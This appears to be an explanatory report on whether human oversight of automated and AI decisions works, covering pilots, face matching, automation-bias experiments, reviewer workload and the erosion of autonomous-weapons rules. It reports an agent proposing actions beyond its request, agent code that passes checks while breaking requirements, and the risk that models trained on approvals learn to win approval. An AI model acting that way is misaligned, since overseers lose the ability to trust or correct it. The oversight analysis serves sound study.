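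Pilots' unions oppose removing the second pilot. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, accepts in a paper for the UN's aviation body that automation can make two pilots safer but argues that it cannot compensate for removing one. Unions of cabin crew, engineers and other transport workers joined the campaign in December 2026, according to ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*. The unions have an interest in protecting jobs, as manufacturers do in selling aircraft. An organised group with an interest in the rule helps to keep it in place, and most people subject to automated decisions about loans or benefits have no such group.

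The financial reward may also be smaller than either side suggests. Rutten and colleagues expected little economic benefit unless regulators also lengthened the maximum working day for pilots, and found no sign of plans to do so. But an airline that had paid for the new equipment would have a strong reason to ask for that change.

The United States, by contrast, recently tightened its two-pilot rule for some business jets. The FAA requires two pilots on certain older Cessna Citations but had let specially trained pilots fly them alone. *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that the exemption lasted 40 years and covered about 1,250 aircraft. The FAA ended it in September 2026, citing "widespread noncompliance" with the training conditions, according to *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (Godlewski, 2026). The training was supposed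 to make up for the missing second pilot, but the agency found improper training and falsified records among the companies that provided it.

*Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* (Ryan, 2026) reports that two industry groups questioned the decision and asked for the data behind it. A month later the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, supported looking for alternatives (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*). One possibility is to approve a modification to the aircraft. Inspectors would find it easier to check that a jet has the equipment than that each of its pilots has trained properly.

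### Two people for a face match

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act applies a two-person rule to remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply to systems that only check whether someone is who they claim to be, such as a passport gate. It takes effect in December 2027, along with the Act's other oversight duties for remote biometric identification.

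The word "separately" is the most valuable part of the article. Suppose a system produces 100 false matches, and each officer wrongly confirms 10% of those they see. If the officers judge independently, both will confirm one false match on average. If the second officer copies the first half the time, the number rises to between five and six. But the Act's recitals suggest that a log of the two verifications could be enough, and a log can record two confirmations even if one officer never examined the match.

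Even two honest officers may not be independent, because facial recognition software picks out people who look like the suspect. Both officers then compare the same two similar faces, and a resemblance that fools one may well fool the other. In 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams for theft after software matched his old driving licence photo to security footage and a security contractor then picked him out of a set of photos. She had not seen the theft, only the same footage. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based on a face match followed directly by such a photo line-up. They need independent evidence linking the suspect to the crime, which is a stronger protection than having a second person check the same picture.

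The article also makes a large exception, allowing EU or national law to lift the requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if legislators consider it disproportionate. In these fields, a false match can lead to someone losing their freedom, and officials have the most reason to say they cannot wait for a second opinion.

### What carries over to AI

Physical and technical barriers transfer best, provided the AI cannot operate them. American nuclear weapons, for example, contain two independent switches that block the electrical energy needed for detonation, and one of them opens only on a signal expressing human intent. According to the Department of Defense's handbook, the weapon cannot store that signal, so a person must enter it. An approval code for a dam or a bank transfer should likewise not be in any file, inbox or device that the AI can read. Digital controls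 need extra care, since the Department of Defense warns that newer technology may bring cyber vulnerabilities into nuclear systems.

Independence is harder to build, because it depends as much on what information the approvers use as on how many of them there are. One approver could work from the original documents and record a decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, while the other uses the AI freely. If they disagree, a third person can examine the case. This takes more work than having both read a summary, so it suits a short list of grave decisions and would be impractical for cooling settings that change every five minutes.

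Responsibility should go to a named person who can also stop the system. Holding an operator accountable for software that the operator cannot override repeats the position of the 737 MAX captains. Another useful model is 14 CFR 91.3, which lets a pilot deviate from the rules in an emergency. A similar rule could allow an operator to let an AI reroute electricity without approval during a storm, as long as the operator files a written report every time. The aviation rule requires a report only on request, but a control room would have few enough emergencies to report them all. Routine use of the emergency power would then be easy to spot.

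The Air Force requires each member of a two-person team to be able to recognise an incorrect act. Applied to AI, this standard would rule out a reviewer who cannot tell a bad recommendation from a good one. The Air Force also forbids two people with only provisional certification to form a team. By the same logic, an organisation should not pair a newly updated model with a newly hired reviewer, and it should recertify a model after a major update as if it were a new team member.

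Finally, a check takes time, which limits how many decisions anyone can review. At Minot, the first inspection should have taken 45 minutes, so a crew doing nothing else could have completed ten in an eight-hour shift. An organisation could measure how long a proper review takes and cap each reviewer's daily approvals accordingly. If the AI produced more proposals than its reviewers could approve under the cap, managers would have to hire more reviewers, let the proposals wait, or ask openly for permission to take the decision off the reserved list.

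## Can the person who keeps the final say really exercise it?

A cap on daily approvals protects people only if a reviewer with enough time can tell a good recommendation from a bad one. Most rules that keep a human in charge take that ability for granted. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined whether the evidence supports them. He searched for recent laws and bills on AI and privacy, followed up scholarship and news stories, and added manuals and court rulings on two disputed kinds of American risk score. Judges consult one kind about defendants, and child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use the other to decide which families to investigate. He found 41 documents that required or recommended human oversight of government algorithms, and sorted them by their central principle:

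| Approach | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | A token human is enough to escape the rule |
| Stress the official's discretion | 14 | People often reject good advice and follow bad advice |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | No document defines it, and its usual ingredients seldom improve decisions |

Ten of the documents concern the two kinds of risk score, so the counts do not represent the world's laws. Green's conclusions depend more on the research he reviewed about how people use algorithms than on these counts. He concluded that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask of them. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges regularly departed from risk scores, but mostly to detain people whom the scores would have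 released.

He also concluded that oversight rules themselves do harm, because they make a flawed system look safe and shift the blame to junior staff. After the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, Detroit's police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. But the department's leaders had chosen to use the facial recognition software, which the chief had admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

### What happens when people check machines

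Psychologists studied this problem well before modern AI. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulator, some of them with an automated aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed only 59% of the events it failed to report, while students without it noticed 97% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed about 65% of its wrong instructions, although reliable gauges showed otherwise. Researchers call the missed events omission errors and the wrong instructions followed commission errors. According to Green, later research found that training and explicit instructions to verify reduce automation bias but do not remove it.

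Experts are vulnerable too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI had produced. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
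|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers had made up the AI, and no patient's health depended on the answers. A real tool would probably make fewer errors, but it might also earn more trust. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in another experiment, with 223 health professionals, correct AI advice made participants far more likely to decide correctly, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice.

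Current AI agents give people much more to check than a single rating. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 programmers each complete six small tasks with an AI coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. The programmers knew the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed just 28 of the 71 hidden faults (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where the fault remained, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

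The programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Five more minutes may not have exposed the other faults, because a programmer who notices something odd naturally stays longer. Obvious failures made the programmers more careful only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults in the task immediately after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but the result is worrying for anyone who reviews a good system's work, since nearly every case before a bad one will be correct.

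People without technical training do no better at approving an agent's actions one by one. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people on a simulated assistant that proposed 18 actions over a day. Seven went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading recent bank transactions or announcing publicly that the user was travelling. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the excess ones. They may have wanted some of the actions they approved, since 88% were happy for the assistant to phone the airport about a flight.

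Yan let another group set rules in advance for whole categories of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. The group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excess actions it was asked about. The 16 "never" rules blocked all 31 excess actions they covered, without anyone having to stay alert. This is good evidence for firm limits over case-by-case approval, though it also shows that people rarely choose them.

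Better displays don't necessarily make human reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their final answers were not meaningfully more accurate. A reviewer's confidence is therefore poor evidence that the review worked.

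### Where people improved on the machine

The most encouraging case comes from a child welfare tool in Green's survey. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a period when a technical fault made the tool display wrong risk scores for some families. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it misstated the risk, even though overriding some recommendations required a supervisor's approval. They also had the caller's account, so they could assess the family without relying on the score.

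People also seem less prone to automation bias when the task is part of their own job. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that found none all had experts doing tasks that matched their work, while five of the other nine paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Expertise alone is not enough, though, since the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment were doing a familiar task and still followed wrong advice.

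Skill helped in the programming experiment, where advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and beginners 17%. Experience with AI agents made no significant difference. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US Military Academy at West Point had about 60% lower odds than the general public of following wrong advice on an identification task. The comparison can't separate the effect of military training from the kind of person who enters the academy.

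Doctors have had mixed results with language models. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* summarises earlier randomised trials. In one, GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model performed well by itself. A later trial found a modest gain. In a trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable difference between notes by doctors with and without a chatbot's help. That is good evidence that the doctors did not simply copy the chatbot, but it doesn't show that they corrected its mistakes.

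Feedback may help too. Dissanayake and colleagues showed the programmers the results of their first three tasks, and the share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Practice could explain some of the rise. Most officials who approve benefit claims or loans don't get this kind of feedback, because they never learn which of their approvals were wrong.

### Twenty minutes or 48 seconds

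Even a skilled and independent reviewer has limited time. A person who works 480 minutes a day can give 24 cases 20 minutes each. If the organisation sends 600 cases a day, each gets 48 seconds, barely enough to open a file and read its summary.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 exam answers, about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Yan's participants spent about 142 seconds on 18 approvals, just under eight seconds each.

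The best-known example of fast human review comes from Cigna, an American health insurer. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that its doctors had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program called PxDx compared each procedure with the diagnoses for which Cigna would cover it and passed the mismatches to doctors, who could sign the rejections in batches.

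| Review | Time per case | Cases in an eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|
| Careful review in the example | 20 minutes | 24 |
| Heavy workload in the example | 48 seconds | 600 |
| Exam marking, Faas and colleagues | 15 seconds | about 1,970 |
| Approving an assistant's actions, Yan | 8 seconds | about 3,650 |
| Cigna's reported average | 1.2 seconds | 24,000 |

At the reported speed, all 300,000 rejections took about 100 hours of doctors' time. At 20 minutes each, they would have kept about 300 doctors busy for the full two months.

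Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was simple code-matching software that used no AI and sped up payment for common, inexpensive procedures. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. These are fair points about the size of the harm, though a patient might still receive a bill. But they don't explain what the doctor's signature was for. Either matching two codes was enough to settle the question, in which case the software decided it, or the question needed medical judgment, which a doctor can't exercise in 1.2 seconds.

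An organisation with 600 cases a day and one reviewer could instead have the reviewer examine 24 random cases properly. If 5% of the system's decisions were wrong, or 30 a day, the sample would have about a 70% chance of including at least one, and the reviewer would almost certainly discover the problem within a week. But the reviewer would correct only about one of the 30 errors each day, and the other 576 people would get no human decision. Sampling therefore suits decisions that the organisation can reverse. For a reserved decision, the organisation has to hire 25 reviewers or handle fewer cases. Military officers who approve targets quickly also have too many cases per reviewer, and they cannot correct a mistake afterwards.

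### Lost skill, fatigue and blame

Reviewers may also get worse over time. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that automation takes away the practice people need to take over when it fails. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found some evidence of this in Polish endoscopy centres. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their centres introduced AI to help spot growths. The share of patients in whom the doctors found a potentially precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the workload may have contributed to the drop.

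Fatigue can set in quickly. In a 2017 study of reminders in electronic medical records, Jessica Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received per patient visit. A clinician who ignores a reminder does nothing, whereas a tired approver lets the machine act. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) found that people came to rely more over time on tools that gave direct answers, and missed even obvious mistakes when the tools later made them.

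A reviewer who does notice an error may have good reason to keep quiet. The news site STAT reported in November 2023 that managers at a UnitedHealth subsidiary wanted patients' nursing home stays kept within 1% of the length forecast by nH Predict, the tool in the Minnesota lawsuit. Staff who strayed from the target risked discipline, even though the recommendations were formally theirs.

Suppose the blame for wrongly overriding the machine would damage a reviewer's career ten times as much as the blame for wrongly approving its decision. To protect her career, she should override only if she is more than 10/11, or 91%, sure that the machine is wrong. She would then approve a decision she thought was 80% likely to be wrong.

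Following the system doesn't always protect people either. In 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with another ship, and ten sailors died. Its new navigation system had let steering control pass between stations without the crew realising, and the notice showing which station had control was in very small type. As Crootof and colleagues recount, the Navy charged the captain with homicide and then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers. The captain eventually pleaded guilty to a lesser charge.

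Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents make these problems worse and that extended use weakens the attention and skill that oversight requires. An agent's user has to pursue a goal, approve actions, check facts and foresee consequences all at once, while the agent produces plans and reports faster than anyone can read them.

They also describe a possible feedback loop, which they predict but have not observed in a deployed system. If developers treat users' approvals as a sign of success and train on them, a tired user who approves smooth summaries teaches the next model to write smoother ones. This is plausible because developers already train models on human ratings, and people tend to rate agreeable answers highly.

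### Redesigning the job

Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of measures for the people who build and use agents:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The reviewer records a decision before seeing the AI's |
| Decision design | The agent presents related actions together, after software has checked whatever needs no judgment |
| Behavioural monitoring | Managers plant known errors to see whether the reviewer catches them |
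| Training | Staff regularly do the task without AI |
| Workload | Reviewers take breaks and rotate between tasks |
| Role design | The reviewer does not benefit from approving, and has no output target |

Managers could plant errors to measure how often a reviewer catches the system's mistakes. If a system is wrong in 0.1% of cases, a reviewer who checks 600 cases a day sees only about three real errors a week, too few for a reliable measurement. Six planted errors a day would add 30 test cases a week. A reviewer who caught only 12 of them would be doing about as well as the programmers in Dissanayake's experiment. The software would have to stop any missed test case from taking effect.

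Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results against staff. People may also dislike tools that make them think harder. The researchers answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines by noting that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent acts. They also reject the idea that better-aligned AI will soon make oversight unnecessary, because developers who train on tired people's approvals may get systems that have only learned to win approval. Their most dependable measures are those that still work when the reviewer is inattentive, such as breaks, rotation and planted errors.

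The AI can also give no answer when it is unsure, so that the reviewer has to work the case out. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that this approach helps overall but increases false negatives. In medicine, a false negative is a missed condition, so withholding an answer may itself mislead the reviewer.

Green doubts that redesigning the reviewer's job is enough, and would make agencies justify a system before they use it. They would first ask whether the use is so objectionable that no level of accuracy could excuse it, which he believes is true of police facial recognition. They would then consider how much the decision depends on individual judgment and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs judgment and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide alone. If a fixed rule can settle the matter and the algorithm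 is reliable, people can rely mostly on the algorithm, and too much human involvement could make the results worse. In mixed cases, people should decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm helps them.

Agencies would have to produce that research by testing people and the algorithm together, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the officials who would use the algorithm. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report before the system went live. Green points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. Green's process would be slow, and a small town could hardly afford its own experiments. It also holds a new algorithm to a higher standard than the officials it would assist, whose error rates may never have been measured.

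Crootof and colleagues want regulators to treat the person and the machine as one system, and they take no position on which of the two should make a decision. They warn of the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they notice that machines are fast and people understand context, then put a person beside the machine and expect the strengths of both. They may instead get a slow process in which the person copies the machine.

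American railway regulation requires designers of automatic train control to give the operator enough warning before she must act, and timely feedback on what the system did and why. Displays may use no more than seven colours. Companies must also write down their assumptions about how people will perform, so that they can later compare them with experience. After Three Mile Island, nuclear regulators likewise required control rooms designed around human abilities. Such rules are expensive, and Crootof and colleagues accept that they may be harder to justify where mistakes do not kill or injure people.

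Both proposals would require testing people and machines together, but they differ on what the person is for. Green argues that even a perfect reviewer would lend legitimacy to an unjust system. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles for the person, and catching errors is part of only one. A person may also give reasons, accept responsibility, slow a process down, or protect the dignity of the people affected. A prisoner at a parole hearing may reasonably want a human to listen, even if that person never improves on the algorithm's forecast. At a dam or a missile base, the reviewer's main job is to prevent a disaster, so one who cannot catch errors adds little except delay.

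### Five conditions for a real final say

Faas and colleagues cite a philosophical account by Sterz and others in which an overseer needs the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own conduct, and the motivation to do the job properly. The experiments and cases suggest a more practical version:

| Condition | What it requires | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Evidence that does not come from the AI | The reviewer sees only a score or a summary |
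| Time | Enough minutes for the difficulty of the case | Cases arrive faster than anyone can read them |
| Competence | Skill at the task itself, kept up by practice | Staff know the software but can no longer do the work |
| Freedom to disagree | No penalty for a reasonable override | Managers set a target for agreement |
| Power to change the outcome | The action waits for the decision, and a refusal stops it | The system acts first, or simply proposes the same thing again |

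A review fails if any one of these five conditions is missing. If each held in 90% of cases, independently of the others, all five would hold in only 59%. The caseworkers who applied Michigan's wage averaging met some of the conditions, but they had no power to change the rule that produced the errors.

Organisations can supply some conditions more easily than others. They can change a target with a memo, or have an engineer make software wait for a signature. Giving people time to review each case costs the most, because the expense grows with the number of cases. Competence takes the longest to rebuild once experienced staff have left, so an agency that waits until its system fails before training people to decide without it may have nobody to do the training.

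## How do these bans wear away?

A ban erodes when it gradually loses its effect while its wording stays the same or loosens little by little. When the ban starts, the people who must decide may have all the time, skill and independence they need. Years later, it may still be in force while a machine decides nearly every case. Tired reviewers cause some of this erosion, but managers can also cause it through ordinary decisions, each made for a sensible reason.

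One American military rule has faced most of these pressures. Since 2012 the Department of Defense has required that weapons with autonomous functions let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The current version is *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

### Why each step looks safe

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard, because rubber seals in a booster rocket failed in the cold. The design allowed for no damage to these seals, but one came back eroded from a 1981 flight. Engineers studied it and decided that enough safety margin remained, and the flights continued. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with the damage they had already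 accepted. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". On her account, nobody had to be reckless for the standard to loosen a little each time, and the engineers followed NASA's procedures throughout.

A clean record after a ban is loosened is weak evidence that loosening it was safe. Suppose a change raises the chance of disaster from 1 in 10,000 operations to 1 in 1,000. The next 100 operations still have about a 90% chance of all going well, so managers will probably notice nothing and feel free to make another change. They would need about 3,000 operations without a disaster to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 1,000.

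Vaughan's idea is easy to apply in hindsight. Organisations also relax rules because they have learned that a precaution was needless, and before an accident this looks the same as the drift Vaughan describes. But even after the widely publicised loss of Challenger, NASA spent years accepting that foam broke off the fuel tank and struck the spacecraft, and in 2003 a foam strike led to the loss of a second shuttle, Columbia.

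One defence is to compare each change with the original standard instead of the latest version. The Pentagon's directive does this by requiring a new review by senior officials if a modified autonomous weapon's algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings "substantially differ" from what they approved. If ten software updates each widen the area a weapon searches by 10%, no single update looks substantial, but the area ends up 2.6 times as large. However, the directive doesn't define "substantially", and the working group that can advise on whether a weapon needs review does so only on request.

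### An undefined standard

The directive's glossary defines "failure" at length but deliberately leaves "appropriate levels of human judgment" undefined. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level differs between weapons, settings and even functions of the same weapon. A ship under missile attack has seconds to respond, while officers may plan a strike on a bridge for days, so no single fixed level would suit both.

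The rule is also weaker than many people think, because American policy does not ban weapons that choose their own targets. According to the Service, human judgment means broad involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control. A commander could judge that an area contains only enemy tanks, launch a weapon that hunts for them, and have no further part in the attack.

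Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than its text. One told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". But the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". The two are consistent only if deciding to launch counts as being in the loop.

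Violations of a vague standard are hard to see. If the Pentagon required two minutes of review for each target, a commander who allowed one minute would be breaking the rule. If the rule requires only "appropriate" review, the commander can argue that one minute is enough, and later that 30 seconds is.

### Calling the decision support

Rules on AI decisions seldom cover AI advice, so organisations have a reason to describe a system as an adviser and add a person whose review may be a formality. Courts have documented this practice, including in a case where Uber could not show that its staff played much more than a symbolic part in closing drivers' accounts.

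Under the directive, autonomous weapons generally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. "Semi-autonomous" weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, need no such review. Their software may still find and identify possible targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide the missile. The operator must keep control over the selection, but the definition doesn't set a minimum for how much time or evidence the selection requires.

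Suppose a drone's software finds 40 vehicles, labels 12 as hostile and highlights one. An operator who taps the highlighted box after three seconds has formally selected the target, just like one who studies the video for five minutes first. The general duty of appropriate judgment applies to both, but only someone who knows how long the operator looked could tell the two cases apart. Nobody has published a case of the Pentagon mislabelling a weapon in this way, so this kind of erosion remains a possibility for this directive.

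### Moving the choice upstream

An organisation can also keep the final decision human and automate the steps that determine it. This usually begins because there is more information than people can read. Staff let software filter the cases, and in time the people who sign off see only what the filter has passed. Credit scores are the best-documented example. German banks refused almost everyone with a low SCHUFA score.

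*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that this shift is under way in war. People tend to apply the directive to the drone or missile that carries out a strike, but armies increasingly use software that combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and could soon decide when and what to strike. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, who wrote the paper, would count such software as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The directive applies only to weapons, so it may not cover a program that only produces lists of targets.

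Their definition would close part of the gap, but it would still miss a program whose list an officer approves in seconds, because the approval counts as intervention. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that people do not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, which makes any definition based on the term easier to argue around.

An error made early in the process can pass through every later human check. NOTUS reported that at the start of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that they had listed as a military site, reportedly because their data were out of date. Nobody has shown that AI caused the error, and people have made similar errors without AI. But an officer who approves a strike from a list can seldom check whether an entry is out of date.

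### Exceptions that become routine

Strict rules need exceptions for emergencies. Each time someone uses one and nothing goes wrong, the next request is easier to grant. In the documented case, again from NASA, managers made the seal damage a formal bar to launching the shuttle in July 1985, then waived the bar for every flight up to and including Challenger's last. Similarly, the FAA's permission for some business jets to fly with one pilot began as an exemption and lasted 40 years.

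The Pentagon's directive has standing exemptions and a waiver. Certain defensive weapons can skip the senior review if a person supervises them and they attack objects, not people. In 2012 this exemption covered the defence of bases and of vehicles with people aboard. The 2023 version added remotely piloted and autonomous vehicles. That is reasonable, since no human life is at stake in the drone. It also means the exemption can cover more weapons as the Pentagon deploys more drones.

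The deputy defence secretary may waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not define urgency or set a time limit on the waiver. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the Pentagon was staying quiet about its reviews of autonomous weapons even after the 2023 update. The number of waivers is not public either, so outsiders cannot tell whether they have become routine.

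Congress has tried to track changes to the directive and the use of waivers. The defence act for fiscal year 2024 required a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive, and the next year's act required annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons until 2029 (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). The act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees of each waiver within 30 days, giving the reasons and expected duration. But the Pentagon does not have to tell them when a waiver outlasts that duration, or send updates on one with no end date. Basumallik and colleagues recommend closing both gaps.

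The *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, a bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin (2026), shows how hard it is to write a waiver that will not spread. It would forbid the Pentagon to use AI to launch nuclear weapons, to track people in the United States without an individual legal basis, or to kill with autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". Only the last ban has a waiver. Only the defence secretary could grant it, for up to a year, and would have to notify Congress within five days.

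The secretary would also have to certify that extraordinary circumstances require the waiver and that the system errs no more often than trained people doing the same job under the same conditions. The second condition will become easier to meet as machines improve. Once a weapon meets it, the only remaining condition would be "extraordinary circumstances," and the secretary decides what those are. The bill allows renewals for up to a year and sets no limit on their number, so a secretary could keep a weapon in operation for ten years by signing a temporary waiver each year.

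Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI* reports that experts disagreed about the bill. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association called its exceptions very strict, but conceded that a determined Pentagon would always find a way round Congress. Roberto González, an anthropologist who writes on military technology, thought the undefined word "appropriate" could make the bill meaningless. John Ramming Chappell of the Center for Civilians in Conflict preferred requiring Congress to vote before a system is used.

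Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would let the Pentagon field fully autonomous weapons only after a joint resolution of approval. If Congress does nothing, a weapon stays out of use under her bill but stays in use under Slotkin's. Since legislatures often do nothing, Gillibrand's approach should resist erosion better, though it could also delay a weapon that troops need quickly.

### More cases than people

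Software can multiply the number of proposals with almost no extra work. Unless managers hire more reviewers, each proposal gets less review time, even though nobody has decided to weaken the rule.

The most serious allegation concerns Israel. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call reported, from interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that the army had used a program called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly checking that the person was male. According to the article, the army knew from a sample that about 10% of the names were wrong.

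The Israeli military denied this account. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently under international law.

One officer could review 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days at 20 seconds each, but would need more than 1,500 days at 20 minutes each. The six officers said they had taken part, and their accounts agree, but they are anonymous and no outsider has confirmed how long reviews took. The denial concerns what the procedure required, while the officers described what they did, so both could be partly true. Records of how long each file stayed open would help settle the matter.

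American forces used AI targeting tools in striking more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to Responsible Statecraft. That figure alone does not show that officers rushed their approvals, because planners may have prepared many targets beforehand and many officers may have shared the work.

Budgets give a clearer sign of where volume is heading. The Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group began in late 2025 with $225 million, and the request for fiscal year 2027 was about $54 billion, or 240 times as much, according to CSIS. For the same year, the Pentagon proposed cutting the budget of its independent weapons-testing office by two-thirds, Liang reports. Congress may change both requests. If it approved them, a much smaller testing staff would have many more weapons to evaluate.

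### Rivals' speed

A government that fears a faster opponent has a reason to shorten the human step in its decisions, and the opponent can then cite that as a reason to do the same. According to the Congressional Research Service, American officials have said for years that the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. Basumallik and colleagues report that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy memo of January 2026 contained the phrase "speed wins" and stated that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

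Battlefield conditions also put pressure on these bans. Bondar and Mande write that a strike with one small drone in Ukraine typically takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensors and a commander who approves the attack. Drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides. Jamming can cut the link between pilot and drone, so letting the drone finish the attack by itself is attractive. If a person chose the target before the link failed, the United States would still class the weapon as semi-autonomous. The next step would be a drone that finds another target if the first has moved.

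Claims about rivals are often the reason for loosening a ban further, so they deserve checking. Bondar and Mande urge the United States to start experimenting because Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". Earlier in the same paper, they write that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the drone itself, and that Russia has come closest. The earlier statement supports much less urgency. Governments' sense of pressure from rivals is well documented, but the claim that it will lead them to remove human judgment entirely is a prediction.

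Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under a UN convention on conventional weapons since 2014, but they have not agreed on a treaty that would bind every side. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for one by 2026, but the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026 ended without binding rules. The forum works by consensus, so a few states can block what most of the others want. About 30 countries favour a ban, but the United States does not, and argues that automated targeting can be more accurate and spare civilians. The lack of a treaty makes every national limit harder to keep, even though there was never an international limit to erode.

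### Rewriting the rule

An institution that wrote its own rule can openly revise a phrase when the rule becomes inconvenient, and then comply with the new version. This is the best documented of the mechanisms. Britain, for example, replaced most of its ban on automated decisions with a right to ask for a review.

At the Pentagon, the change began with contracts. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) lists three memos on AI and innovation dated 9 January 2026. That day Hegseth also told the department to make AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. American policy allows autonomous weapons, so the term covers them. It therefore removed suppliers' own limits and left the Pentagon's directive as the main restraint.

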